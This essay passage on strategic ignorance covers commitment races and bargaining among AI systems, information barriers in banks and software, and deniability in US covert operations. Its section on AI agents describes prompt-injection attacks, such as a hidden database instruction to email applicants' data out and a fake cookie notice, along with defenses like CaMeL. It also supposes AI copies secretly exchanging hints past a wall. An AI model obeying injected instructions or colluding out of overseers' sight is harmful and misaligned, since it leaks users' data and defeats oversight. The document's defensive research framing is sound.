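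## Is there still reason to avoid thinking about what other agents will do?

The constant-policy argument assumes that an agent can settle its whole policy before it learns anything. No real agent can do this, because working out a good policy takes computing time, and reasoning is a way of learning. By the time an agent has thought enough to choose well, it may have worked out something it would have been better off not knowing.

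### Reasoning as a way of looking

In the $1,000 version of Nesov's problem, the best policy before the coin toss was to pay the predictor $100 on heads. Another version replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and counts an even digit as heads. An agent that has never calculated the digit has no reason to expect even rather than odd, so paying on even is still the better policy.

But an agent with enough computing time can find the digit without observing anything. If the digit is even, paying then looks like a certain loss of $100, and the case in which the agent would have won is mathematically impossible. An agent that acts on this result will refuse to pay.

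An updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy by the probabilities it had at the start. That clearly means setting aside how a coin landed, but it is much less clear which results of its own reasoning the agent should set aside, because it also needs mathematics to evaluate its policies. It can't set aside every result and still choose sensibly, so it has to stop thinking at some point and commit to a policy.

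Thinking about a rival raises the same difficulty. In Chicken, Ann can learn what Bob will do by reasoning about his incentives, without seeing his car. If Bob can predict that she will conclude he is going straight, he can count on her to swerve, just as he could if she had looked.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose, even if someone created it to exploit them. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, unless it fears getting a reputation for giving in. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to yield. The agent that binds itself first can therefore get much more than the others, so each hurries to be first. An agent loses this race if it learns of another's commitment while it is still free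 to respond, so the time at which each agent commits matters little.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each lock their own steering wheel before finding out whether the other has done so. A driver who waits will see whether the other's wheel is locked, and will swerve if it is. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, in which each averages 2. Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Bob's are the same with the roles reversed.

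| | Bob locks his wheel | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann locks her wheel | 0 | 4 |
| Ann waits | 1 | 2 |

Ann does better by locking if she thinks Bob is less than two-thirds likely to lock. If each driver thinks the other has a one-half chance of locking, both lock and they crash. In another equilibrium, each locks with probability two-thirds. They then crash almost half the time and average 1.33 each, compared with 2 if neither could lock.

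Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that bind themselves early to resist and punish bullying, but with different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose the two, Ann and Bob, later have to divide 12 units of a resource, of which Ann can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them 6 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 8. If each has committed to the solution that favors it, their demands add up to 14, and each will punish the other for a demand it considers unfair. Kokotajlo worries that the race pushes agents to make commitments while they still know too little to make good ones, though he doesn't predict that such disasters will be normal.

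Being able to make conditional commitments doesn't automatically solve this. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AI systems that, before either can verify what the other has done, each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed. But an agent known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

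### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that the underlying problem arises for every piece of information, whether an agent observes it or works it out. An agent that lets a fact affect its conduct can adapt to circumstances, but others may be able to steer it by exploiting its response. Ignoring the fact prevents this, but the agent may then act foolishly when the fact matters.

An agent might try to avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Soto replies that the same problem arises in the procedure for deciding what to use. Suppose Ann learns that Bob has locked his wheel and then considers whether to use this fact. Using it gets her 1 and ignoring it gets her 0, so she will use it, and Bob can count on that. She could have fixed a rule beforehand for ignoring such facts, but that would have meant choosing a policy in advance, based only on what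 she knew at the time.

The trade-off is easier to manage when the agent can foresee how it will use a fact. If it knew that it would need the digit of pi only to answer a quiz question, it could commit to calculating the digit and using it only for the quiz. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee where a fact will matter.

Yudkowsky holds that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant. Soto's argument is mostly compatible with this for an agent that already has a good policy. The difficulty arises while the agent is still working out which policy to adopt. Soto thinks it less likely than not that superintelligent agents would all handle the trade-off the same way, or would easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. But he allows that they might learn which subjects are usually safe to think about.

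### Answering an unfair demand

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents can split 10 units if they agree on how, and get nothing otherwise. The first considers an equal split fair, and the second has committed to demanding 6. Yudkowsky would have the first agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the second gets slightly less than 5 on average. The same rule works for larger demands.

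| Amount demanded | Chance of agreement | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under 5 | About 3.33 |
| 8 | Just under 5/8 | Just under 5 | About 1.25 |
| 9 | Just under 5/9 | Just under 5 | About 0.56 |

A demander that can predict this response gains nothing by asking for more than 5, however early it commits. The responder therefore has no reason to avoid hearing the demand or thinking about it. But the rule leaves the responder worse off when someone makes an unfair demand anyway. If the demand is for 6, the responder gets about 3.33 under the rule, but would get 4 if it always gave in.

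The rule also limits the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. If Bob demands 8 of the 12 units and Ann thinks he deserves 6, she agrees slightly less than three-quarters of the time, so they lose about a quarter of their deals but don't go to war.

Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning but pointed out that an agent that weighs only consequences, as he narrowly defined it, wouldn't follow it, because it would always take 4 rather than nothing. He wasn't confident that developers would build AI systems to reason as Yudkowsky does. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, said he didn't know how to extend the rule from this one game to a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution would have to look like.

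### Postponing thought about adversaries

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) recommends deliberate ignorance. It argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent comes under pressure only when it learns what another has committed to, and it can put this off by refusing to simulate the other. Under this proposal, each agent takes its time, chooses a moderate demand before learning the other's commitments, and commits to a limited punishment in case the demands overlap.

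In the essay's example, two agents each demand 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 percent each, losing 6 points in total because their demands overlapped by 2.

The essay's author soon noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might decide to yield to anyone who had committed to an ultimatum without knowing that the agent would yield. This exception seems safe because it rewards only those who couldn't have been counting on it. But if many agents adopt it, those that commit without thinking will do best, and the race to commit will start again. The author also worried that an agent deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine its counterpart too accurately.

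Kokotajlo has suggested something similar but less drastic. An agent could bind itself early to a cautious plan under which it keeps learning and reasoning but puts off thinking much about what potentially exploitative agents might do. It would then be much better informed when it had to choose its commitments. For this to work, the agent must adopt the plan before it learns too much about the others, and it must eventually think about them to bargain well.

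DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), explains why this kind of ignorance could also influence a rival. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet do so credibly. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects the commitment to affect what she does. She can discourage him by visibly blocking herself from learning about his commitments until she is ready. But Bob may do the same, and both may then commit to incompatible demands.

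### Revising a commitment after a new idea

An agent that binds itself early may not even have imagined some possibility that matters. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a perfect predictor. If she goes straight and the predictor swerves, she gets 0. If the predictor goes straight, she gets −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. She commits to going straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve.

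Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors might do so no matter what she does. An agent that ignored new ideas would stick to its commitment. An open-minded updateless agent instead estimates the probability it should have assigned to this possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability.

| Probability Alice should have given to a predictor that always goes straight | Always go straight | Swerve if the predictor goes straight |
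|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 percent | −1 | −1 |
| 20 percent | −2 | −1 |

Alice should therefore swerve if that probability is above 10 percent. But an ordinary predictor can exploit this by going straight, because it foresees that doing so will give her the new idea and make her swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her commitment whenever revising would let others exploit her, but then she would crash into any predictor that really does always go straight. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the open-minded policy even though others can sometimes exploit it.

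Abram Demski has defended open-mindedness by showing how badly fixed initial probabilities can mislead an updateless agent. Suppose an agent initially thinks it has a 50 percent chance of finding itself in a world ruled by lizards, who will richly reward it if its policy elsewhere is to act on what it has learned in the ordinary way. It then finds itself on Earth and meets Nesov's predictor. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse to pay, and no amount of evidence that it is on Earth will change this, because it still chooses by its original probabilities. Demski concludes that an agent needs a way to revise those probabilities as it works out what they should have been.

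Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off but can help an agent decide which partial commitments are worth making. Open-mindedness weakens the case for early ignorance, because an agent that can revise a commitment loses less by making it too soon. But other agents may then find the commitment less convincing.

### Making clashes less harmful

Agents can also make a clash less harmful to themselves without agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes some of them better off and none worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who, instead of fighting over territory, could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning it as it would in a war.

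*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs a safe Pareto improvement for the game of Chicken. The drivers first commit to what they will really do after each possible pair of announcements, and then each announces "dare" or "swerve".

| | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
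| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The gains come from a third action, conceding, which only the second driver can take. It gives the first driver 8 units and the second nothing, so the second would never choose it alone. But the drivers can commit to using it and then sharing the 8 units. If they both announce "dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

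Every payoff in the new game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This leaves each driver's preferences among acts unchanged, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people would play the new game as they would have played the old one. The drivers can then accept the change even if each expects the other to swerve. Drivers with those expectations would not want to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

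This change also halves the harm from knowing, and it reduces the advantage of committing first without removing it. In the original game, drivers who can't see each other's moves average about 2.67 in the equilibrium where both randomize, while a driver who visibly looks first gets 1. In the new game, the figures are about 3.83 and 3, so the loss from looking falls from about 1.67 to 0.83.

Such improvements require trustworthy commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching how the game is played. In their 2026 work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that in randomly generated games, improvements are possible much more often when players can also promise to pay each other.

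Agents must also want to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider AI assistants that can read each other's code while choosing among three possible times for a meeting. The first is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favorite, there is no meeting and both users get 0. The assistants could instead keep their demands but fall back on the third option if the demands clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent prefers to be willing to fall back at least this far. Each then does at least as well as if it had accepted the other's favorite.

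One assumption is that others won't punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate. According to DiGiovanni's research agenda, this assumption could fail because of Soto's trade-off. An agent that fears exploitation may avoid detailed information about its counterpart and rely on a crude sign, such as whether the counterpart accepts safe Pareto improvements at all. It might then demand more from counterparts that do. DiGiovanni also warns that agents could make hasty commitments that rule out such improvements later.

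### What an agent could still safely study

After these replies, an agent still has a narrow reason not to know what other agents have committed to, or would commit to. This reason is strongest before the agent has settled its own commitments. It applies only if the others can predict the agent's reasoning and are strong enough for their threats to matter, which is most likely among agents of comparable ability.

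Little of this applies to physics, biology or engineering. Learning how a protein folds doesn't reveal what a rival has demanded, and the rival usually gains no leverage by predicting that an agent will learn it. Better technology may even make the agent harder to threaten. Someone could in principle base an offer like Nesov's on any scientific fact, as with the digit of pi. But an agent with no reason to expect such an offer should also consider that someone might reward it for knowing the fact. If it avoided learning the fact, it would give up the ordinary uses of that knowledge for a very speculative benefit.

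The boundary is less clear where science helps to predict other agents. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate what its counterparts are like by considering how their reasoning evolved. Biology and history would then be directly relevant to bargaining. Soto notes that even thinking about basic game theory can reveal something about a rival's strategy. Engineering can also affect bargaining if it shows an agent how much damage a rival could do to it, since the agent may then be more willing to give in.

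Large simulations raise a stranger version of the problem. The April 2025 essay describes a hypothetical civilization that simulates alternative versions of its past for research. In some simulations, it finds a hostile AI that expects to be simulated and threatens whoever is watching. The researchers wanted to know how history might have gone, but they have learned of another agent's commitment before making their own.

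AI research is probably the hardest subject to classify. An AI system that studies how developers train models, perhaps to improve its successors, will also learn how its likely counterparts reason. It can't easily make its commitments first and do this research later, because the research could provide the tools for making commitments that others can verify.

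## Can knowledge be walled off instead of refused?

An organization can learn something and still keep it from whoever has to negotiate, trade or decide. Auster and Dana give an example from American football, in which most players on a team are better off not knowing that their next play is a trick. Defenders watch how their opponents move to guess where the ball is going. A blocker who thinks the play is an ordinary run will block as he always does, so his movements won't give the trick away. Only the few players who carry out the trick need to know about it.

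In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser treats a group's ignorance as a matter of how knowledge is distributed among its members. In a double-blind drug trial, for example, the experimenter keeps doctors, patients and data analysts from knowing who received the drug. Letting them know and telling them to disregard the information would be less reliable, because people who try to ignore something they know don't fully succeed.

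### What a wall is worth

An information barrier keeps knowledge held by one part of an organization from reaching another part. It is most useful when the same knowledge helps in one activity and does harm in another. In the earlier old-paintings example, a buyer who knew no more than the seller gained $50 per painting on average, while one known to be an expert gained only $25. Suppose the buyer is a firm that also values paintings for insurers, and expertise is worth another $30 per painting in that business.

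| | Gain from buying | Gain from valuing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has no experts | $50 | 0 | $50 |
| Its experts advise both businesses | $25 | $30 | $55 |
| A wall separates experts from buyers, and the seller trusts it | $50 | $30 | $80 |
| The same wall, but the seller does not trust it | 0 | $30 | $30 |

In the last row, the seller asks $1,050 because she thinks she is dealing with an expert. The firm's buyers can't tell originals from copies, so they won't pay more than $650, and there is no sale. This makes a genuine wall that nobody believes in worse than no wall. Choosing between $600 and $1,050, the seller will ask $600 only if she thinks the chance that the experts are advising the buyers is less than about 18 percent.

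### Advisers and traders in investment banks

An investment bank advising on a merger learns things that could move the companies' share prices, and its traders may deal in those shares. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to have and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of material nonpublic information, meaning facts that would matter to investors but aren't yet public.

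Rule 10b5-1, set out in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, gives banks a reason to keep traders ignorant. In general, anyone who trades while aware of material nonpublic information counts as trading on the basis of it. But a firm has a defense if it can show that the person who decided to trade was unaware of the information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to keep such people from breaking the law. These may include policies that prevent them from learning the information.

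The same rule has a defense based on commitment. Before learning inside information, a person can adopt a written plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future trades, or a formula for them. Company directors and officers must wait 90 to 120 days before trading under the plan, and any change to the amount, price or timing counts as a new plan. An executive with such a plan can keep learning company secrets because they no longer affect the trades. A wall instead keeps the secrets from a trader who is still making new decisions.

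The law firm Proskauer says that brokers divide their staff into private-side and public-side groups. Private-side groups, which routinely receive confidential information, typically work in separate areas and can't trade in the securities concerned. Public-side groups, such as sales and trading, are supposed to work without that information. Pinedo (2012) explains in *Good Walls, Better Compliance* that a "control room" in the compliance department usually manages the barrier between them. Advisers tell the control room about their deals, and it decides which companies to put on a monitoring list. Compliance staff then look for suspicious trades.

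Outsiders can't see what a trader knows, so they look for indirect evidence, such as key-card records, lists of who heard about a deal, and unusual trades by newly opened accounts. In 2012, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reported on examinations of 19 brokers. According to the SEC's press release, people with confidential information often talked informally to people in sales and trading and left no record. Some senior executives received information from one business while overseeing another that could profit from it, with little or no monitoring. The law firm Proskauer adds that some private areas had glass walls.

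A written barrier is not enough without procedures to enforce it. Day describes Sidoti, a broker whose chief executive had conflicting roles in research, investment banking and advising a fund. Sidoti adopted policies to separate these activities, but it violated section 15(g) because its procedures were not reasonably designed to enforce those policies.

### Clean rooms and filter teams

Software companies use a similar division to reproduce what a competitor's program does without copying its code. Copyright protects the way a program is written but doesn't stop others from independently writing a program that does the same job. In clean-room design, one team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer may check that the specification contains no protected code. A second team, which has never seen the original code, then writes a new program from the specification.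 In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used this method to make a substitute for IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer.

If the competitor sues, the company can show a court who was on each team, what they had seen before, and what passed between them. In *NEC v. Intel*, decided by a federal court in California in 1989, NEC had an engineer write microprocessor code without access to Intel's version. His code resembled Intel's in places, which helped convince the court that the task explained some of the similarities between the two companies' products. A clean room is no defense against a patent claim, because a company can infringe a patent without having heard of the invention.

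When investigators seize files that may include a suspect's confidential communications with a lawyer, prosecutors use a filter team of government lawyers and agents who aren't working on the case. The team reads the files first, holds back the privileged documents, and passes on what the prosecutors may see. A judge can hear complaints about the procedure.

Suspects have reason to be wary, since the filter team and the prosecutors work for the same government. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to let a government team make the first review of documents that a grand jury had demanded. It cited the prosecution of the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, in which a filter team had given investigators tapes of his conversations with his lawyers. Judges sometimes appoint an independent lawyer, called a special master, to do the screening. This makes the wall easier to trust, but it takes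 more time and money.

### The wall before September 11

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes how harmful separating information can be. A 1978 law allowed US officials to wiretap suspected foreign agents under different rules from those for criminal cases. In 1995, the Justice Department issued procedures for how intelligence investigators shared information with prosecutors, to stop prosecutors from using these wiretaps to get around the criminal rules. The Commission found that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. Many FBI agents came to believe that they couldn't share any intelligence with criminal investigators, even if it hadn't come from these wiretaps.

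In late August 2001, the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. An agent investigating the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* wanted to help, but an FBI analyst told him he couldn't because he was working on a criminal case. He protested that someday someone would die because of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules, and that the agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* investigation. The FBI gave the search to another agent, who had no experience of such cases and had not found Mihdhar by September 11.

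Much of this loss came from people thinking the wall was stricter than the written rules made it. But this mistake is predictable when people can get into trouble for sharing too much and seldom for sharing too little. It is also hard to know when an exception would be worthwhile, because the person with the information may not know what others could do with it, and the others can't ask for something they have never heard of. A bank's control room reduces this problem because its staff can see information on both sides of the wall, though secrets can then leak from the control room too.

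### Software that plans without reading

Designers of AI agents use walls to protect the agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps such instructions away from the part of the system that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's steps.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program sets out which tools to use, in what order and under what conditions.
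2. An ordinary piece of software runs the program. If a step involves interpreting untrusted text, such as finding Bob's address in some messages, a second model reads the text. This model can't use any tools.
3. The software stores the answer without showing it to the planning model, and labels it with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against security rules and blocks any action that would break them.

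The planning model therefore chooses a plan before it sees any untrusted text. A hidden instruction can change the address that the second model finds, but it can't add a new step to the plan. Not seeing the text protects the planner in much the same way that crying too loudly to hear a threat protects Schelling's child.

This security reduces usefulness, though estimates of how much vary widely. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test that includes office, banking and travel tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security rules turned on. These tests used different setups, so the figures aren't directly comparable. CaMeL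 also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical task it took in 2.82 times as much text as an unprotected agent and produced 2.73 times as much.

Planning without looking is harder when an agent operates a computer by viewing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear. The planner's programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

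It also remained open to a different attack. If someone put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, for example, the program would follow its usual instructions for dismissing them and click on the advertisement. Soto's trade-off applies here too, since a plan that responds to what is on the screen gives others a way to steer it.

A system of several agents can leak even if each agent has its own wall. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked such a system to send someone a summary of job applicants' details. They hid an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data. But the second included it in its request to a third, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email. They propose a successor, multi-CaMeL, which uses separate channels for instructions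 and data so that untrusted text stays untrusted as it moves between agents.

| | No walls | A wall inside each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Drop in task success, average of five models | None | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Drop in task success, two strongest models | None | 13.4 points | About 14 points |

The bottom two rows come from a separate set of tasks without attacks. The drop was smaller for the strongest models, so walls may reduce performance less as models improve. The security results apply only to the attacks tested. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of these attacks without any walls, but stronger attacks have worked against every leading model in other tests.

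Another design, *APPA* (2026), lets an agent inspect untrusted material in an isolated branch, so that reading it doesn't restrict everything the agent does afterward. In tests, it completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected trials.

### Forgetting after use

An agent may also be able to learn something, use it and then erase it. Soto raises this possibility for an agent that needs a digit of pi for one purpose but would later be better off not knowing it. Schelling thought no player could convincingly commit to forgetting, but software can restore a version of itself saved before it learned the fact.

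Researchers have applied this to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) presents a simulated marketplace in which AI buyers inspect information and can then forget it. Inspecting before buying led to better results. *Conditional Recall* (2025) analyzes a similar game, in which a buyer can take a pill that makes him forget the information if he decides not to buy it. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), the AI model that inspects the information can create another model to help it judge, and that model can do the same.

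In these markets, sellers are more willing to show what they have to an agent that can reliably forget it, so that agent may be able to search more widely than one that can't forget.

Forgetting is often incomplete because the agent still knows what it decided. One yes-or-no decision reveals little, but 20 of them can be enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. An agent that repeatedly looks at a secret, answers a question about it and forgets it may eventually work out the secret from its own answers. Zhou and Zhang (2026) also warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that stored results can outlast an agent's access to their source. To forget a fact completely, a system would have to find and erase everything derived from it.

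### Dividing knowledge among copies

An AI system could start a new copy of itself for each job and give it only the information it needs. This should cost much less than separating people, because the copies don't need separate offices or meet informally, and the system can record every message between them. Even the screen-reading version of CaMeL processed only 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent.

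But copies of the same model share everything they learned in training, so a wall between them can block only what they learn later. A model that had read a competitor's code in training couldn't serve as the second team in a clean room. Copies also reason alike, so one can more easily guess what another is hiding. A copy that has to negotiate without seeing the company's accounts might suspect they look bad.

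Copies may also have less reason than people to respect a wall. A banker who passes on a tip risks prison, and a colleague might report him. If all the copies have the same goal, they could gain by exchanging hints, and none would have a reason to report the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research showing that an observer may have to combine evidence from several AI agents to detect secret cooperation between them.

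A copy can also accidentally reveal what it knows to the other side. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), an AI agent shopped for a consumer whose circumstances it knew. Another model read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Its estimates closely tracked the true figure, even after the researchers removed details of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation. It may therefore be safest never to tell the negotiating copy a fact that needs protecting, much as the homeowner in the earlier example didn't tell her agent the lowest price she would accept.

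A system can benefit from a wall without convincing outsiders that the whole system is ignorant. In Chicken, Bob only needs to know that the copy driving the car can't see him, and that no copy that can see him can message the driving copy or take the wheel.

Some of this may be possible to prove. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents bargain over an invention inside secure hardware, where they can examine it without releasing it. Such hardware can also give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. With a design like CaMeL, outsiders could also inspect the agent's plan. Nikolaou and colleagues have built a tool that checks a plan against security rules before the agent carries out any of it.

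It is harder to prove that the system's owner will let the ignorant copy decide. If Bob goes straight, the owner might replace that copy with one that has seen him and will swerve. A wall therefore depends on the owner's commitment to leave the decision to the ignorant copy. This may be easier than committing to a complete policy, because the owner has to specify only which copy will decide and what it will know, not a response to every situation.

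If outsiders accept such a commitment, the system as a whole can learn anything, as long as the copy that makes the decision doesn't have the information. But this doesn't help against someone who can pressure the part that has it. A bank can keep the safe's combination from a clerk, but that won't stop a robber who can force the clerk to call the manager.

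## Why do states and companies that collect so much also arrange not to know?

Governments and large companies gather huge amounts of information, and some also keep it from particular people. According to US government figures, Congress provided $76.5 billion for the national intelligence program and $29.8 billion for military intelligence in fiscal year 2024. For 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion. Yet US officials have kept presidents uninformed about secret operations, and technology companies that spend heavily on research have told their engineers not to read patents.

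The barriers in banks and software keep a fact away from someone whose decisions it would distort. Officials and managers often want instead to protect someone from blame. Plausible deniability lets a responsible person credibly deny knowing about something or authorizing it. The person may really be ignorant, or may know but leave no proof. Outsiders often can't tell which, but only real ignorance limits what the person can use in making decisions.

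### From hiding a government's role to shielding a president

The idea entered US policy as a way of deceiving foreigners. On June 18, 1948, the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, issued directive NSC 10/2. According to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, the directive ordered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to conduct "covert" operations, planned so that outsiders would not see the government's part in them and so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they came to light. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* lists propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for underground resistance movements among the activities the directive covered.

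Nothing in this definition requires anyone inside the government to be ignorant. The officials who order an operation know about it and stay silent.

In 1975, a U.S. Senate committee chaired by Frank Church reported that officials had since extended the doctrine to their own superiors. The committee was investigating plots against five foreign leaders, including the CIA's attempts to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965. It found that subordinates sometimes didn't fully inform senior officials, so that those officials could later deny knowledge. Groups of advisers acted as "circuit breakers", considering secret operations so that the president didn't have to. People also spoke in euphemisms, which the committee noted a president could use to hint at what he wanted.

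Vague language caused confusion. At a meeting in August 1960, President Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Patrice Lumumba, the premier of the newly independent Congo. The committee thought it likely that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, took this as authority to have Lumumba killed, though testimony from some of Eisenhower's officials tended to contradict the idea that the president had intended an assassination. The CIA sent poison to the Congo but never used it, and the committee found no evidence of American involvement when Lumumba's Congolese rivals killed him in early 1961.

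The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* describe a similar confusion in 1962, after someone at a meeting raised the possibility of assassinating Cuban leaders. John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles, testified that he had immediately made clear that nobody was to discuss or condone it. But William Harvey, a CIA officer, may have been unsure whether McCone objected to assassination or only to putting the subject in writing.

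The committee called this extension of plausible denial absurd. A superior has to understand a plan to approve it, but can't truthfully deny knowing about a plan they understand. A euphemism is supposed to allow both but may allow neither, because the superior can learn too much to deny the plan honestly and too little to judge it.

Keeping superiors uninformed also takes away their chance to stop a plan. Harvey and Richard Helms, another senior CIA official, said they hadn't needed to tell McCone about a plot to kill Castro with the help of gangsters, because Dulles had already approved it. McCone might have judged the plot differently, but he couldn't reconsider it because he hadn't been told.

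Deniability failed to hide American involvement, since the plots became public, but it partly protected presidents. After taking testimony from more than 75 witnesses, the committee still couldn't determine whether any president had authorized the assassination plots. It couldn't even tell whether the evidence was unclear because officials had hidden an order or because nobody had given one. It held presidents responsible anyway, saying that if they didn't know about the plots, they should have. Under that standard, a leader gains much less from not knowing.

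### Poindexter decides not to ask

John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, stated the motive most clearly. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran while seeking the release of American hostages. Officials diverted about $4 million of the proceeds to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had cut off military aid to them.

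Poindexter told Congress in July 1987 that he had approved the diversion without consulting Reagan. In the transcript published by Brown University, he says he made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President", to insulate him and to provide "some future deniability". Poindexter said that for about nine months he discussed the matter only with Oliver North, the member of his staff who ran the operation. He also said he would very likely have told Reagan if Reagan had asked.

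Poindexter was certain that Reagan would have approved. If he was right, telling Reagan would not have changed the decision and could only have exposed him to political damage. But Poindexter could have tested that belief only by asking him. A lawyer for the committees suggested that Reagan should have had the choice, given how much harm the diversion could do him. Poindexter replied that this hadn't occurred to him.

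On this account, a subordinate chose strategic ignorance for Reagan, guessing that he would want it. Reagan's conduct made this easier. According to *President Reagan*, the report by the Independent Counsel who investigated the affair, Reagan chose extreme secrecy, bypassed Congress and then did not monitor the activities he had authorized.

Other evidence makes Poindexter's story harder to judge. The Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter* recounts that at his trial for obstructing and lying to Congress, he shifted his emphasis, arguing that Reagan had approved his actions. This didn't directly contradict his testimony to Congress, because the charges concerned the cover-up and not the diversion itself. A jury convicted him in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions the next year because of problems with how that testimony was used.

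The Independent Counsel found no direct evidence that Reagan knew about the diversion. But he doubted that Reagan would have put up with Iran's repeated affronts in 1986 unless he knew that the sales were helping to fund the contras. Only Poindexter could have given direct evidence, and North had destroyed the documents that might have settled the question.

Poindexter also protected Reagan by destroying the only signed copy of an order in which Reagan had retroactively authorized the CIA's part in an arms shipment to Iran. Reagan knew about the order because he had signed it, so destroying it only removed the proof and kept others from finding out what he had known. The diversion was different, because Poindexter says he kept the president himself from knowing about it.

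Either way, the protection was temporary. Poindexter lost his job when the diversion became public in November 1986. He and North had deleted more than 5,700 computer messages, but the White House still had copies on backup tapes.

### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

A government can also know something and avoid saying so officially. In 1985, Congress passed the Pressler Amendment (*22 USC 2375*), which barred military aid to Pakistan unless the president certified in writing each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would help keep it from getting one. The administration badly wanted the aid to continue because Pakistan was channeling American support to guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

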